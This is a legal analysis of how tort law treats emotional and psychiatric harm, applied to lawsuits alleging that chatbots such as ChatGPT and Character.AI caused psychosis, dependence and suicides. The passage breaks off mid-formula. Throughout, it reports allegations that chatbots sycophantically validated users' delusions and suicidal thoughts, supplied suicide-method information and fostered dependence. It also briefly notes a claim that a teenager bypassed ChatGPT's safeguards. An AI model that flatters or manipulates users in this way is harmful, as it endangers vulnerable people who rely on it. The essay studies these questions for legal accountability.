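Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. For negligence that causes only emotional harm, courts began with the opposite rule, that there is no duty, and then made exceptions.

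A plaintiff with a bodily injury can also claim for the mental suffering it causes, as "pain and suffering". Like the man in the example, the man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT was paranoid and hallucinating. If a shop had carelessly sold him bromide as table salt, he could have claimed for his terror as well as for the poisoning. The man in the example may get nothing for similar symptoms, because they did not result from a bodily injury such as poisoning.

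### From physical impact to the bystander rule

The oldest American limit is the impact rule, which requires some physical contact. In 1896, New York's highest court rejected a claim by a woman who had miscarried after a streetcar company's horses frightened her. She was standing between the horses' heads when they stopped, but they had not touched her. Courts could be generous once there was contact. In 1928, a horse defecating in a circus spectator's lap was enough contact for a Georgia court to let her recover for her humiliation.

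Some states still require physical contact, and others accept physical symptoms instead. *The Future of Emotional Harm* (Grey, 2015) describes a Kansas case about a four-year-old whose driver left him asleep on a school bus. He woke alone in the bus lot and set off on foot to find his mother. Months later, he vomited when he heard about a field trip by bus, and a clinician diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. The preschool disputed neither the diagnosis nor its cause, yet in 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim because vomiting did not count as a physical injury. The court explained that emotional distress is "a common experience of life and is usually trivial."

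A chatbot makes no physical contact with its users, so the claim of the man with psychosis fails the impact rule. In a state that accepts physical symptoms instead, he might rely on weight loss or insomnia, but his claim would then depend on the least important part of his illness.

A later rule, the zone of danger, drops the requirement of physical contact. It covers emotional harm that people suffer because the defendant's negligence put them at immediate risk of physical harm. For example, a pedestrian can recover if a speeding car narrowly misses them. The man in the example was never in such danger. Even if the chatbot had persuaded him that he could step safely off a roof, the rule would cover only his fright at nearly falling, not the psychosis that preceded it.

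California's Supreme Court allowed some witnesses to accidents to recover damages for mental harm in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). A driver had killed a young girl as she crossed the road in view of her mother and sister. The trial court let the sister's claim proceed because she might have been close enough to be in danger herself, but dismissed the mother's because she stood further away. The Supreme Court thought this distinction indefensible and told courts to consider whether the plaintiff was near the accident, saw it directly and was closely related to the victim.

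Lower courts treated these factors as flexible, and the same court replaced them with fixed requirements in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). Maria Thing was nearby when a car hit her son, but she did not see or hear it. She arrived to find him bloody and unconscious, and thought he was dead. The court rejected her claim. To recover damages, a bystander now had to be a close relative of the victim, be present at the event, know that it was injuring the victim, and suffer more serious distress than an unrelated witness would.

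The bystander rule doesn't help the man, because he is the direct victim. It doesn't help a sister who watched him deteriorate either, because it requires her to have been present at the scene of a bodily injury. A psychosis that develops over eight months isn't a bodily injury and has no single scene. The rule therefore excludes both slow harm and mental harm, and the harms chatbots are accused of causing are typically both.

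### The Third Restatement

The Third Restatement, published in 2012, brought these rules together. Section 46 covers emotional harm that someone causes intentionally or recklessly. According to Rabin (2009), this section carried over an existing rule, while sections 47 and 48, on negligence, were new. Section 48 is a version of the bystander rule. Section 47 covers direct victims who suffer serious emotional harm. Its first branch is essentially the zone-of-danger rule, and its second applies to certain activities, undertakings and relationships in which negligence is "especially likely to cause serious emotional harm."

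This second branch is the man's best chance in negligence. It began with claims over corpses mishandled by funeral homes and messages that wrongly announced a death. Among the more recent cases Grey lists, a court in Washington, D.C. allowed a claim against a clinic that wrongly diagnosed a patient with HIV, and Iowa's Supreme Court allowed one against a lawyer who mishandled an immigration case. But a federal court in New York rejected a claim over seven hours in a grounded plane because the distress was not serious enough. Grey adds that courts have given no clear guidance on which relationships qualify.

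Dobbs argues in *Undertakings and Special Relationships in Claims for Negligent Infliction of Emotional Distress* that the usual barriers are inappropriate when a defendant has taken on a duty of care that involves the plaintiff's emotional well-being. On this view, a hospital that loses a newborn should be liable to the mother on ordinary negligence principles. A companion app seems a plausible candidate for the same treatment, because the company offers emotional support and the user comes to rely on it. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes a similar argument by the legal scholar Huntington, who wants the law to take account of the continuing emotional relationship between a user and an AI companion.

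Utah's Supreme Court moved some way in this direction in 2018, in a case where a therapist's suggestive questioning had allegedly led a young child to falsely accuse her father of sexual abuse. The court held that therapists owe a parent in the father's position a duty not to cause severe distress by recklessly creating false memories or allegations. A chatbot that encourages delusions resembles the therapist in this case, since both produce a false belief through repeated conversation. But the therapist was a licensed professional treating a child, and even she would be liable only for recklessness.

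A duty to protect users' mental health is harder to establish for a general-purpose chatbot, because most people use it for tasks like drafting letters and the company can say it never undertook such a duty. The law firm WSHB's guide *Algorithmic Harm and Generative AI Tort Exposure* treats as unresolved whether a chatbot's personalised replies create a duty. It notes that courts have been reluctant to impose such duties on software providers without a special relationship.

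The words "especially likely" create a further problem for diffuse harm. Product A, the companion feature, raises a user's chance of a depressive episode by one in a thousand, so a company could argue with some justification that it is not especially likely to harm anyone. If the harm were bodily, a risk that small would not normally prevent a duty from arising, and the question would be whether the company took reasonable care given how many people it exposed. For emotional harm, the wording emphasizes the risk to each person, so it can exclude a feature that causes 10,000 illnesses.

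### Gottshall and the fear of unlimited liability

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the fullest defence of these limits in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Gottshall* (1994). Two railroad workers had sued their employer, Conrail, under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, a 1908 statute that allows railroad employees to recover for injuries caused by their employer's negligence. Buckner's case note *Consolidated Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1995), which supports the decision, gives the facts in detail.

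In the summer of 1988, James Gottshall was replacing track for Conrail in hot weather with a crew that included Richard Johns, a friend of fifteen years. Conrail knew that Johns had high blood pressure and heart disease. The supervisor allowed no breaks, and after two and a half hours Johns collapsed. Gottshall tried to revive him, but medical help took nearly an hour to arrive, and Johns died. The supervisor had the body covered and ordered the men back to work beside it. The next day, Conrail reprimanded Gottshall for trying to revive Johns. Within days he left work sick and never returned. Doctors diagnosed major depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he had nightmares and thoughts of suicide.

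Alan Carlisle's case had no such event. He supervised train movements around Philadelphia while Conrail cut staff and ran old equipment, and he complained about the hours and the danger. After working twelve- to fifteen-hour shifts for fifteen days in a row, he had a nervous breakdown. A jury found for him.

The federal appeals court ruled for both men. It asked whether the circumstances made it likely that the emotional injury was genuine and serious, then applied ordinary negligence principles. By the time it decided Carlisle's case, it was mainly asking whether the injury was genuine and whether Conrail could have foreseen it. The man with psychosis would have a good chance under this test because he has hospital records and, now that reports of similar cases have been published, a company could hardly claim that his illness was unforeseeable.

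The Supreme Court rejected the test by six votes to three. It accepted that the statute covers emotional injury but limited recovery to workers within the zone of danger. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that judges cannot reliably separate genuine emotional injuries from false or trivial ones, and that such a fact-dependent test would give employers no consistent standard. He added that foreseeability would not limit liability, because almost any distress looks foreseeable afterwards. The Court ordered judgment for Conrail in Carlisle's case and sent Gottshall's back for reconsideration under the new test.

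Buckner accepts that this outcome will leave some genuine injuries uncompensated, but defends it because "a line must be drawn". Otherwise employers would have to protect the "delicate psyches" of their workers, and an employee might bring private troubles to work and blame the job for the symptoms. In Carlisle's case, Buckner says, nobody could rule out with enough certainty that some outside influence had caused the distress.

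Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Blackmun and Stevens, argued in dissent that the number of possible plaintiffs was already limited because only railroad employees can sue under the statute, and that Congress had meant the statute to be more generous than ordinary negligence law. The first point applies partly to chatbots, because a company has a record of its account holders, while a driver cannot know who will witness a crash or hear about it. But ChatGPT is so widely used that even a class limited to its account holders would be enormous.

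Carlisle's case is closer to that of the man with psychosis, because in both the harm built up gradually, without a single event to mark it. The zone of danger test was designed for accidents, and it excludes gradual mental injury no matter how well the plaintiff can prove it.

### Buckley and the fear of future illness

Three years later, the Court decided *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley was a pipefitter whose work covered him in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. One of his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1–5%, and another put it at 1–3%. He had no symptoms, but he sued the railroad for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future check-ups. The railroad conceded that it had been negligent.

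The Court held that asbestos dust on the skin was not a "physical impact" if its only danger was a disease that might appear many years later. Buckley could not recover for his distress until he showed symptoms, and the Court also refused him a lump sum to pay for check-ups. Justice Breyer wrote that some 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. He reasoned that compensating them for their fear could produce "unlimited and unpredictable liability" and leave less money for those who later became ill.

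Buckley argued that his exposure was good evidence that his fear was genuine. The Court replied that the common law uses categories to keep judges from examining genuineness case by case. The Court also raised policy questions and acknowledged that it did not have the answers.

The same reasoning would defeat a claim by a healthy user who learned that months of chatbot use had raised their risk of psychosis and wanted compensation for worry or psychiatric check-ups. It applies to physical illness too, since Buckley feared a bodily disease. When the harm is a risk spread over millions of people, the law is reluctant to compensate anyone before the illness appears.

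Tort law starts to treat body and mind differently once someone falls ill. In *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), the Court allowed workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, to recover for their fear of cancer as well, because they already had a physical disease. The man with psychosis is also ill, but under the zone-of-danger rule he cannot recover even for the psychosis itself.

### The bar for intentional infliction

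A plaintiff can avoid the limits on negligence by showing that the defendant inflicted severe distress intentionally or recklessly, but the test of conduct is much harder to meet. Under section 46, the conduct must be extreme and outrageous, so far beyond human decency that a civilised community would find it intolerable. Grey notes that courts largely presume the distress when conduct meets this test, and generally don't require medical evidence. Courts focus on the defendant's behaviour in these claims, whereas in negligence claims they focus on the injury.

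*Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* defends this arrangement, arguing that the intentional claim covers the serious cases that deserve a remedy. That may be right for harassment by a landlord or debt collector, but the claim does little for people harmed by a company's carelessness. A company can design a chatbot to keep people talking without intending anyone to become psychotic. To show recklessness, the man would need evidence that the company knew of a serious risk to users like him and ignored it. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* reports that the judge dismissed the intentional-infliction claim even in the suit over the death of Megan Garcia's son.

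*Unpacking Emotional Distress* (Chamallas, 2009) discusses a Restatement draft whose illustrations mostly concern discrimination, harassment, and abuse or exploitation in intimate relationships. A friend who spent eight months persuading a vulnerable man that strangers were watching him might well fall into the last group. A chatbot's replies might be outrageous if they came from a person, but the software has no intention in the legal sense, and the company, which does, never chose those replies.

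Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that courts extend the duty of care in negligence to economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. The user whom Gemini told to die would have a stronger claim under this rule, and so might the man with psychosis if the chatbot had manipulated him. The rule would not help product A's users, because the warm, agreeable replies they receive don't resemble any crime or tort.

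### Britain and Canada

In English law, a negligence claim for mental harm requires a recognised psychiatric illness, and people who witness someone else's injury or death face further limits. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), two girls had seen their father collapse and die of a heart attack about fourteen months after a hospital allegedly failed to diagnose his heart disease. The UK Supreme Court rejected their claim by six to one. It held that a relative can recover damages for witnessing an accident, meaning an external event that causes or threatens injury, but not for witnessing a death from disease. Doctors do not owe a patient's family a duty to protect them from that experience.

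In chatbot cases, *Paul* mainly affects users' relatives. The sister who watched a psychosis develop saw no accident, so she would lose in England as well as in California. *Paul* would not decide the man's own claim, because it concerns people whose harm results from an injury to someone else. English courts have also allowed employees to recover for psychiatric illness from overwork if the employer could have foreseen it, so Carlisle might have won in England. Those cases don't settle whether a chatbot company's relationship with its users is comparable to an employer's with its employees.

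Canada has gone further by allowing claims for mental injury without a diagnosed psychiatric illness. In *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), a man's truck was hit in a collision that seemed to leave him unhurt, but his friends and family testified that his personality changed afterwards. Based on their testimony, the trial judge found a psychological injury and awarded him C$100,000. An appeal court reversed the decision because no expert had shown that he had a recognised psychiatric illness. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored the award because it saw no reason to require a diagnosis for mental injury when the law does not require one for physical injury. Plaintiffs must still prove a serious and prolonged disturbance that goes beyond ordinary annoyances and anxieties.

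The man with psychosis would easily meet that standard. Someone with severe emotional dependence might meet it too, which would be almost impossible in most American states. But Canadian plaintiffs must also show that their injury was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude. The court held this in an earlier case about a man who became ill after finding a dead fly in a bottle of water. A chatbot company would probably argue that its product harms only people who are already fragile, and it could point to the earlier diagnoses in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected.

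### Do the courts' reasons hold up?

The fear of fraud is the weakest of the courts' three main reasons. Plaintiffs can also exaggerate back pain, and juries routinely put a value on pain and suffering that they cannot observe. In the Kansas case, the rule meant to exclude invented injuries excluded one that the defendant did not dispute. Grey would leave such questions to juries, with judges screening the expert evidence as they do in other cases. Chatbot cases also come with a written record of the exposure, which courts in 1896 could not have had. The conversations could show when the man's beliefs changed and how the chatbot responded. They would be less useful for showing what else was happening in his life.

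The need to exclude trivial claims is a good reason to require serious harm, as the Canadian standard does, but not to require bodily harm. Gottshall's depression was much worse than many broken wrists, for which an employer can undoubtedly be liable.

Grey also argues that neuroscience has undermined the distinction between physical and emotional harm. The Restatement separates the two partly because others can usually verify a bodily injury, whereas evidence of emotional harm depends on what the plaintiff reports. Research on the brain changes that accompany post-traumatic stress disorder could weaken that contrast. Other scholars, including Fox and Stein, have called for courts to treat physical and emotional harm equally. The argument from neuroscience is persuasive in showing that mental illness is real, but less persuasive in suggesting that it will become easier to prove. A difference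 in average brain activity between patients and healthy people does not establish whether a particular plaintiff is ill, and a scan that did establish it still couldn't show whether a chatbot or a divorce caused the illness.

Chamallas and Kerber, in a 1990 history of claims for fright, argue that the distinction between physical and emotional harm was never neutral. They say the law valued property and physical security above emotional security and relationships, which disadvantaged women. Many of the early plaintiffs were women who had miscarried after a fright, or mothers who had seen a child die. The 1896 case supports their argument particularly well. A miscarriage is a bodily injury, but the court disregarded it because fright had caused it, so the court wasn't separating bodily injuries from mental ones. This history explains how the rules arose and gives a reason to distrust them,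 but it doesn't by itself resolve the worry about unlimited liability, which a court could hold without any view about women.

That worry is most persuasive when the defendant is an AI company. According to Rabin, courts in the early twentieth century also feared a flood of claims over bodily injuries from products and workplaces, and they limited such claims. They later relaxed those limits, and asbestos did bring a flood of claims. Dozens of companies went bankrupt, yet courts did not conclude that people with asbestosis should have no claim, which suggests that a large number of claims is not a sufficient reason to refuse a duty.

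A deterrent should also produce large liability when the harm is large. Courts can reasonably fear liability out of proportion to the harm, and diffuse mental harm does carry that risk. Product A's feature causes only one in 21 of the depressive episodes among its users. If juries awarded damages to every depressed user out of sympathy, the company could pay for 21 times the harm it caused. But this is a problem of proving causation, and it would be just as serious if the illness were cancer. A rule that excludes all purely mental injury also excludes the man with psychosis, even though causation is assumed to be proved in his case.

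Counting the cases that followed when courts relaxed the limits would test the prediction of a flood of claims far better than the reasoning in *Gottshall* does. The counts could come from Hawaii, which stopped requiring physical symptoms in 1970, from Maine, which let a jury decide a claim without them in 1987, or from Canada since *Saadati*.

### From liability to incentives

Grey identifies two generally accepted functions of tort law, compensation and deterrence. To see how limiting claims affects deterrence, suppose each depressive episode that product A causes is a loss worth $20,000, so the 10,000 episodes cost users $200 million. Suppose also that a redesign would prevent all of them and would cost the company $50 million, mostly because people would use the app less. The redesign is worth making, since it saves $150 million overall.

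The company's own calculation depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay:

expected liability = total loss × share of the loss for which victims recover

If the company considers only liability, it will make the change when that share is above 25%. Under a rule that bars claims for purely mental harm, the share is zero, so the company saves $50 million by leaving the feature alone, and its users bear a loss four times as large.

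Product B has a fault that kills 50 people. If one death counts as much as 200 episodes, as in the earlier comparison, the total loss is again $200 million. Families can usually sue over a death, and many will know that the product was involved. If they recover for 40 of the 50 deaths, the company expects to pay $160 million, so it will spend $50 million to fix the fault. The two products do equal damage and cost the same to fix, but the company has a financial reason to fix only Product B.

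Changing the duty rule alone would not make the two equal. Most of product A's victims would never suspect the feature, and those who did would struggle to prove that it caused their depression. If victims recovered 5% of the loss, the company would expect to pay $10 million, which is too little to justify the redesign. The limits on mental harm matter most for people like the man with psychosis, whose injury is severe and has some documentation. They matter less for the most diffuse harms, where the incentive to take precautions would be weak even without them.

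The calculation also leaves out other influences on companies, of which reputation is probably the most important. A company may redesign a product because of bad publicity, fear of regulation or objections from its own staff, even if no court would order it to pay. But bad publicity depends on people noticing the harm, so reputational pressure tends to be weakest where liability is weakest. Customers may even reward the harmful feature. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, a majority picked the sycophantic one.

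More liability can also reduce safety. Ramakrishnan warns that it discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because a company that looks for harm creates evidence for plaintiffs. If a company enrolled 630,000 users in a trial and found that its feature caused depression, plaintiffs could use the result as proof that chatbots can cause the illness. Without the trial, the company could keep saying that nobody knows. Rules that shield companies from claims for mental harm give them less reason to prevent it, but also make it somewhat less risky for them to find out how much harm they are doing. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before anyone is injured, that developers are investigating these risks properly.

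## What the chatbot lawsuits have decided and what they must prove

By early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict on whether a chatbot harmed a user's mental health. Judges have decided which claims may continue and in which courts, but no plaintiff has yet had to prove that a chatbot made anyone ill. Most of what plaintiffs say about the products is therefore still allegation. The best-known cases concern deaths, so the limits on claims for emotional distress matter less in them, but the families still have to show that conversations with a chatbot caused the death.

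### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders, Google and Google's parent company. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), she claimed product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and violations of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. The product claims mattered most because strict product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

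The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 she let the product-liability and negligence claims go ahead but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

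The judge treated the app as a product only for some purposes. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the court separated design from content. The product claims could cover the way the chatbot was built to interact with users, including its default settings, its "reinforcement loops" and its lack of safeguards, but not the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly design and a character's opinion about death is clearly content, but sycophancy is harder to classify. A company's choice to train a model to agree with people looks like design, but the agreement reaches users as text, which looks like content. The headline "product, not speech" also overstates the ruling. The judge only declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

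A trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed this one. Slides from George Mason University (2026) repeat a journalist's description of the ruling as AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", which seems premature. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they settled with several other families at about the same time. They did not disclose the terms. No jury considered whether the app's design had caused the death.

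Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and said it would close the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites the high cost of the business and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

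The bankruptcy suggests that lawsuits can put real pressure on a chatbot company, though the filing doesn't show how much of the trouble came from lawsuits rather than the cost of running the service. Families whose teenage children had died or harmed themselves brought the suits that CBS News describes. Nothing indicates that a slight rise in depression among adult users would have had the same effect.

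It also shows a weakness of liability as a deterrent. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company and leaves plaintiffs to share what remains with other creditors. In his analysis of accident law, Shavell gives this problem as one reason to regulate in advance, since a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. The threat of a $200 million judgment deters a company worth $20 million no more than a $20 million judgment would.

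### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide in April, aged 16. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. Courthouse News quotes their claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever Adam expressed. They say a trusted human might have responded with concern and urged him to get professional help, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports.

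In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict on the facts, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still say harmful things in between. A jury would have to decide how the conversations as a whole affected him.

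Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for all eight to be managed together as the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request in February, over the objection of the Raines and one other plaintiff. By then there were twelve cases, and the title had become "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The order decided only that the cases belonged together. It also paused them until a coordinating judge took over, which partly explains why there have been so few rulings on their substance. By December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December,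 describes families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Five of the original eight cases concerned deaths. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder, and in two of those three also suicidal thoughts. In all eight, the lawyers' basic argument to the San Francisco County Superior Court is that the model GPT-4o was defective because of features such as its persistent memory, humanlike manner and sycophancy, and that OpenAI failed to warn users. Relatives of people who died can also sue for wrongful death without having witnessed anything. In four of the five death cases, they also rely on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety statute can itself be evidence of negligence, and no similar statute makes it a crime to encourage a delusion.

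### Suits over psychosis without a death

The suits that Garrett Works and Mariah Hill filed in October 2026 may be the clearest tests of how courts treat purely mental injury. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT manipulated both over several months until they developed psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted an authoritative source of information. Both are now recovering, though the lawyers say they may have lasting scars. The lawyers expect both cases to join the coordinated proceeding, and neither had a reported ruling by early December.

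Works and Hill closely resemble the man in the previous section, who spent six weeks in hospital with psychosis but was never in physical danger. California is one of the better states for such a claim, because in 1980 its Supreme Court stopped requiring physical injury for some direct victims of negligence, although they must still show that the defendant owed them a duty. Product liability may present a separate obstacle, because the version of strict liability that many states adopted from the second *Restatement of Torts* covers "physical harm" to the user. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe these suits as personal-injury actions, but OpenAI could reply that the rule wasn't written for injuries like delusions.

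Two other suits are even further from a bodily injury or a clear-cut illness. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, sued in May 2026 over several months of alleged psychological harm. According to Tech Observer, his complaint includes claims for emotional distress and, unlike most of the others that don't involve a death, does not centre on psychosis. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. The suicide attempt is a visible event, but bipolar disorder also causes mania in people who have never used a chatbot.

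A user whose low mood lasted longer because of a companion app would have a weaker case than any of these plaintiffs. That user would have no hospital record or striking transcript, and a lawyer paid out of the winnings would have little reason to take the case.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's main legal argument in San Francisco is that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, the plaintiffs will lose their strict-liability claims and will have to prove negligence. That would hurt some plaintiffs more than others. A family may be able to prove negligence from internal warnings about self-harm, but someone who became dependent on the chatbot would first have to show that OpenAI had a duty to prevent dependence.

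The argument has some force because product liability developed around objects like cars and drugs, which are the same for every buyer, while ChatGPT composes a new reply for each user, somewhat like an adviser. But the plaintiffs say that OpenAI gave one model, with the same tendencies, to hundreds of millions of people, which seems more like a manufacturer's decision than a single piece of bad advice.

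OpenAI also relies on free speech and on the limits of its duty to strangers. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

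OpenAI has had less success in delaying cases. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over the two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he doubted the parallel state case would settle everything. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

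### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits, which share lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI deceptively said its products were safe when they were harmful.

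A state suing under consumer-protection law avoids several obstacles that a private plaintiff faces. It generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. It does not have to identify a person the product made ill, establish that the company owed that person a duty, or fit the illness into a category that tort law recognises. It can seek penalties and a court order that changes how the company behaves. Florida's statute, for example, allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

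Suppose product A's maker advertises its companion feature as good for users' mental health. A trial showing that depression rises from 2.0% to 2.1% would be useful evidence that the claim is false, even though nobody could identify the 10,000 users the feature made ill. Statistical evidence is enough because the question is whether a statement about the product was true. If the company had promised only an entertaining companion, the state would have a much weaker deception claim. Because such claims depend on what a company says about a risk, a company can sometimes reduce its legal exposure by saying less, without changing the product.

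The states have also emphasized harms that are easy to see. Bernard and Hendrix find that the harms in the complaints are mostly physical or could lead to physical harm, including violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of paranoia and delusions. The states mention damage to critical thinking too, and they cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion mainly as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to build dependency. Leading with deaths makes sense before a judge or jury, but these officials have built their cases largely around physical danger even though they don't have to prove an injury to any individual.

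### General and specific causation

Private plaintiffs have to prove both general causation, meaning that a product can cause a given kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's harm. The distinction comes mostly from cases about drugs and chemicals, where courts usually expect population studies as evidence of general causation and medical evidence about the plaintiff for specific causation.

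Evidence of general causation is still weak for chatbots and psychosis. It consists mainly of case reports and accounts like the 185 that Morrin and colleagues studied, none of which includes a comparison group. OpenAI could point to the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a relationship-seeking chatbot made no measurable difference to average emotional health after a month. A plaintiff could fairly answer that an average over adults who chatted ten minutes a day is poor evidence of how a chatbot affects a vulnerable person who chatted for hours a day over eight months.

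Courts may not require population studies in every case. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The judge relied on her messages and the surrounding events, without needing a study to show that messages can influence a despairing person. If courts treat a chatbot as they treated Carter, a transcript containing explicit encouragement may be enough to get a case to a jury. Many plaintiffs will fail on general causation before reaching a jury if courts instead treat it more like a chemical. The comparison with Carter seems reasonable for a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but it doesn't help with product A, whose replies are warm and contain nothing a reader would object to.

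### Suicide as an intervening act

Suicide also raises a problem of proximate cause. Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death, because the person had deliberately chosen to die. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide, as a hospital or jail does, or where the defendant's wrong had caused a mental illness that took away the person's control. Many courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable.

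The exception for mental illness may explain how the lawyers describe the deaths in the coordinated cases. The summary of each death refers to an "AI-related delusional disorder" along with suicidal thoughts and death. A family that relies on this exception has to prove that ChatGPT caused a mental illness and that the illness led to the suicide, so it must prove mental harm even when it seeks compensation for a death. Works and Hill say they had a similar illness and survived, which leaves them with fewer claims.

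Foreseeability should be easier to prove. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. In cases over later deaths, it would be difficult to argue that nobody could have expected suicidal people to use the product. The estimate is less useful for earlier events, where plaintiffs would need internal documents to show what the company knew.

### Prior illness and the chat logs

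An earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. Under a long-established rule, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for all the fractures the crash causes, but not for any the person already had. The man with bipolar disorder would have to show that ChatGPT brought on a manic episode or made one worse, and a court could limit his damages to the added harm. Measuring that harm requires an estimate of how he would have fared without the chatbot.

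A case is stronger when the user had no history of illness, and plaintiffs' lawyers emphasise this. Tech Justice Law describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, as healthy, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes the chatbot a more likely explanation than it would be for someone with a long history of depression. But the lack of a known history is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people who die by suicide showed no earlier sign of illness to anyone around them.

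A chat log records every message and when it was sent, whereas a worker with lung disease may have to reconstruct decades of dust exposure from memory. The log can show whether the safeguards responded and who first raised a subject, which matters in the Habib case because the family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical themes unprompted.

The chat log can't show how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. Mathias's father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. This establishes the topic of the conversations, but a teenager already drawn to such ideas might have sought them out. Each side can also quote selectively from thousands of messages, as the dispute over Adam Raine's conversations suggests. Some plaintiffs may have further evidence, such as symptoms that faded when they stopped using the chatbot and returned when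 they started again. Doctors use this pattern to judge whether a drug caused a reaction, though it is less conclusive for illnesses that come and go on their own.

### The more-likely-than-not rule and product A

Specific causation is where product A's users would lose. In a civil case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the product was more likely than not the cause, meaning a probability above 50%. When the only evidence is statistical, courts commonly estimate the probability from the two rates:

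probability of causation = (rate with the feature − rate without it) ÷ rate with the feature

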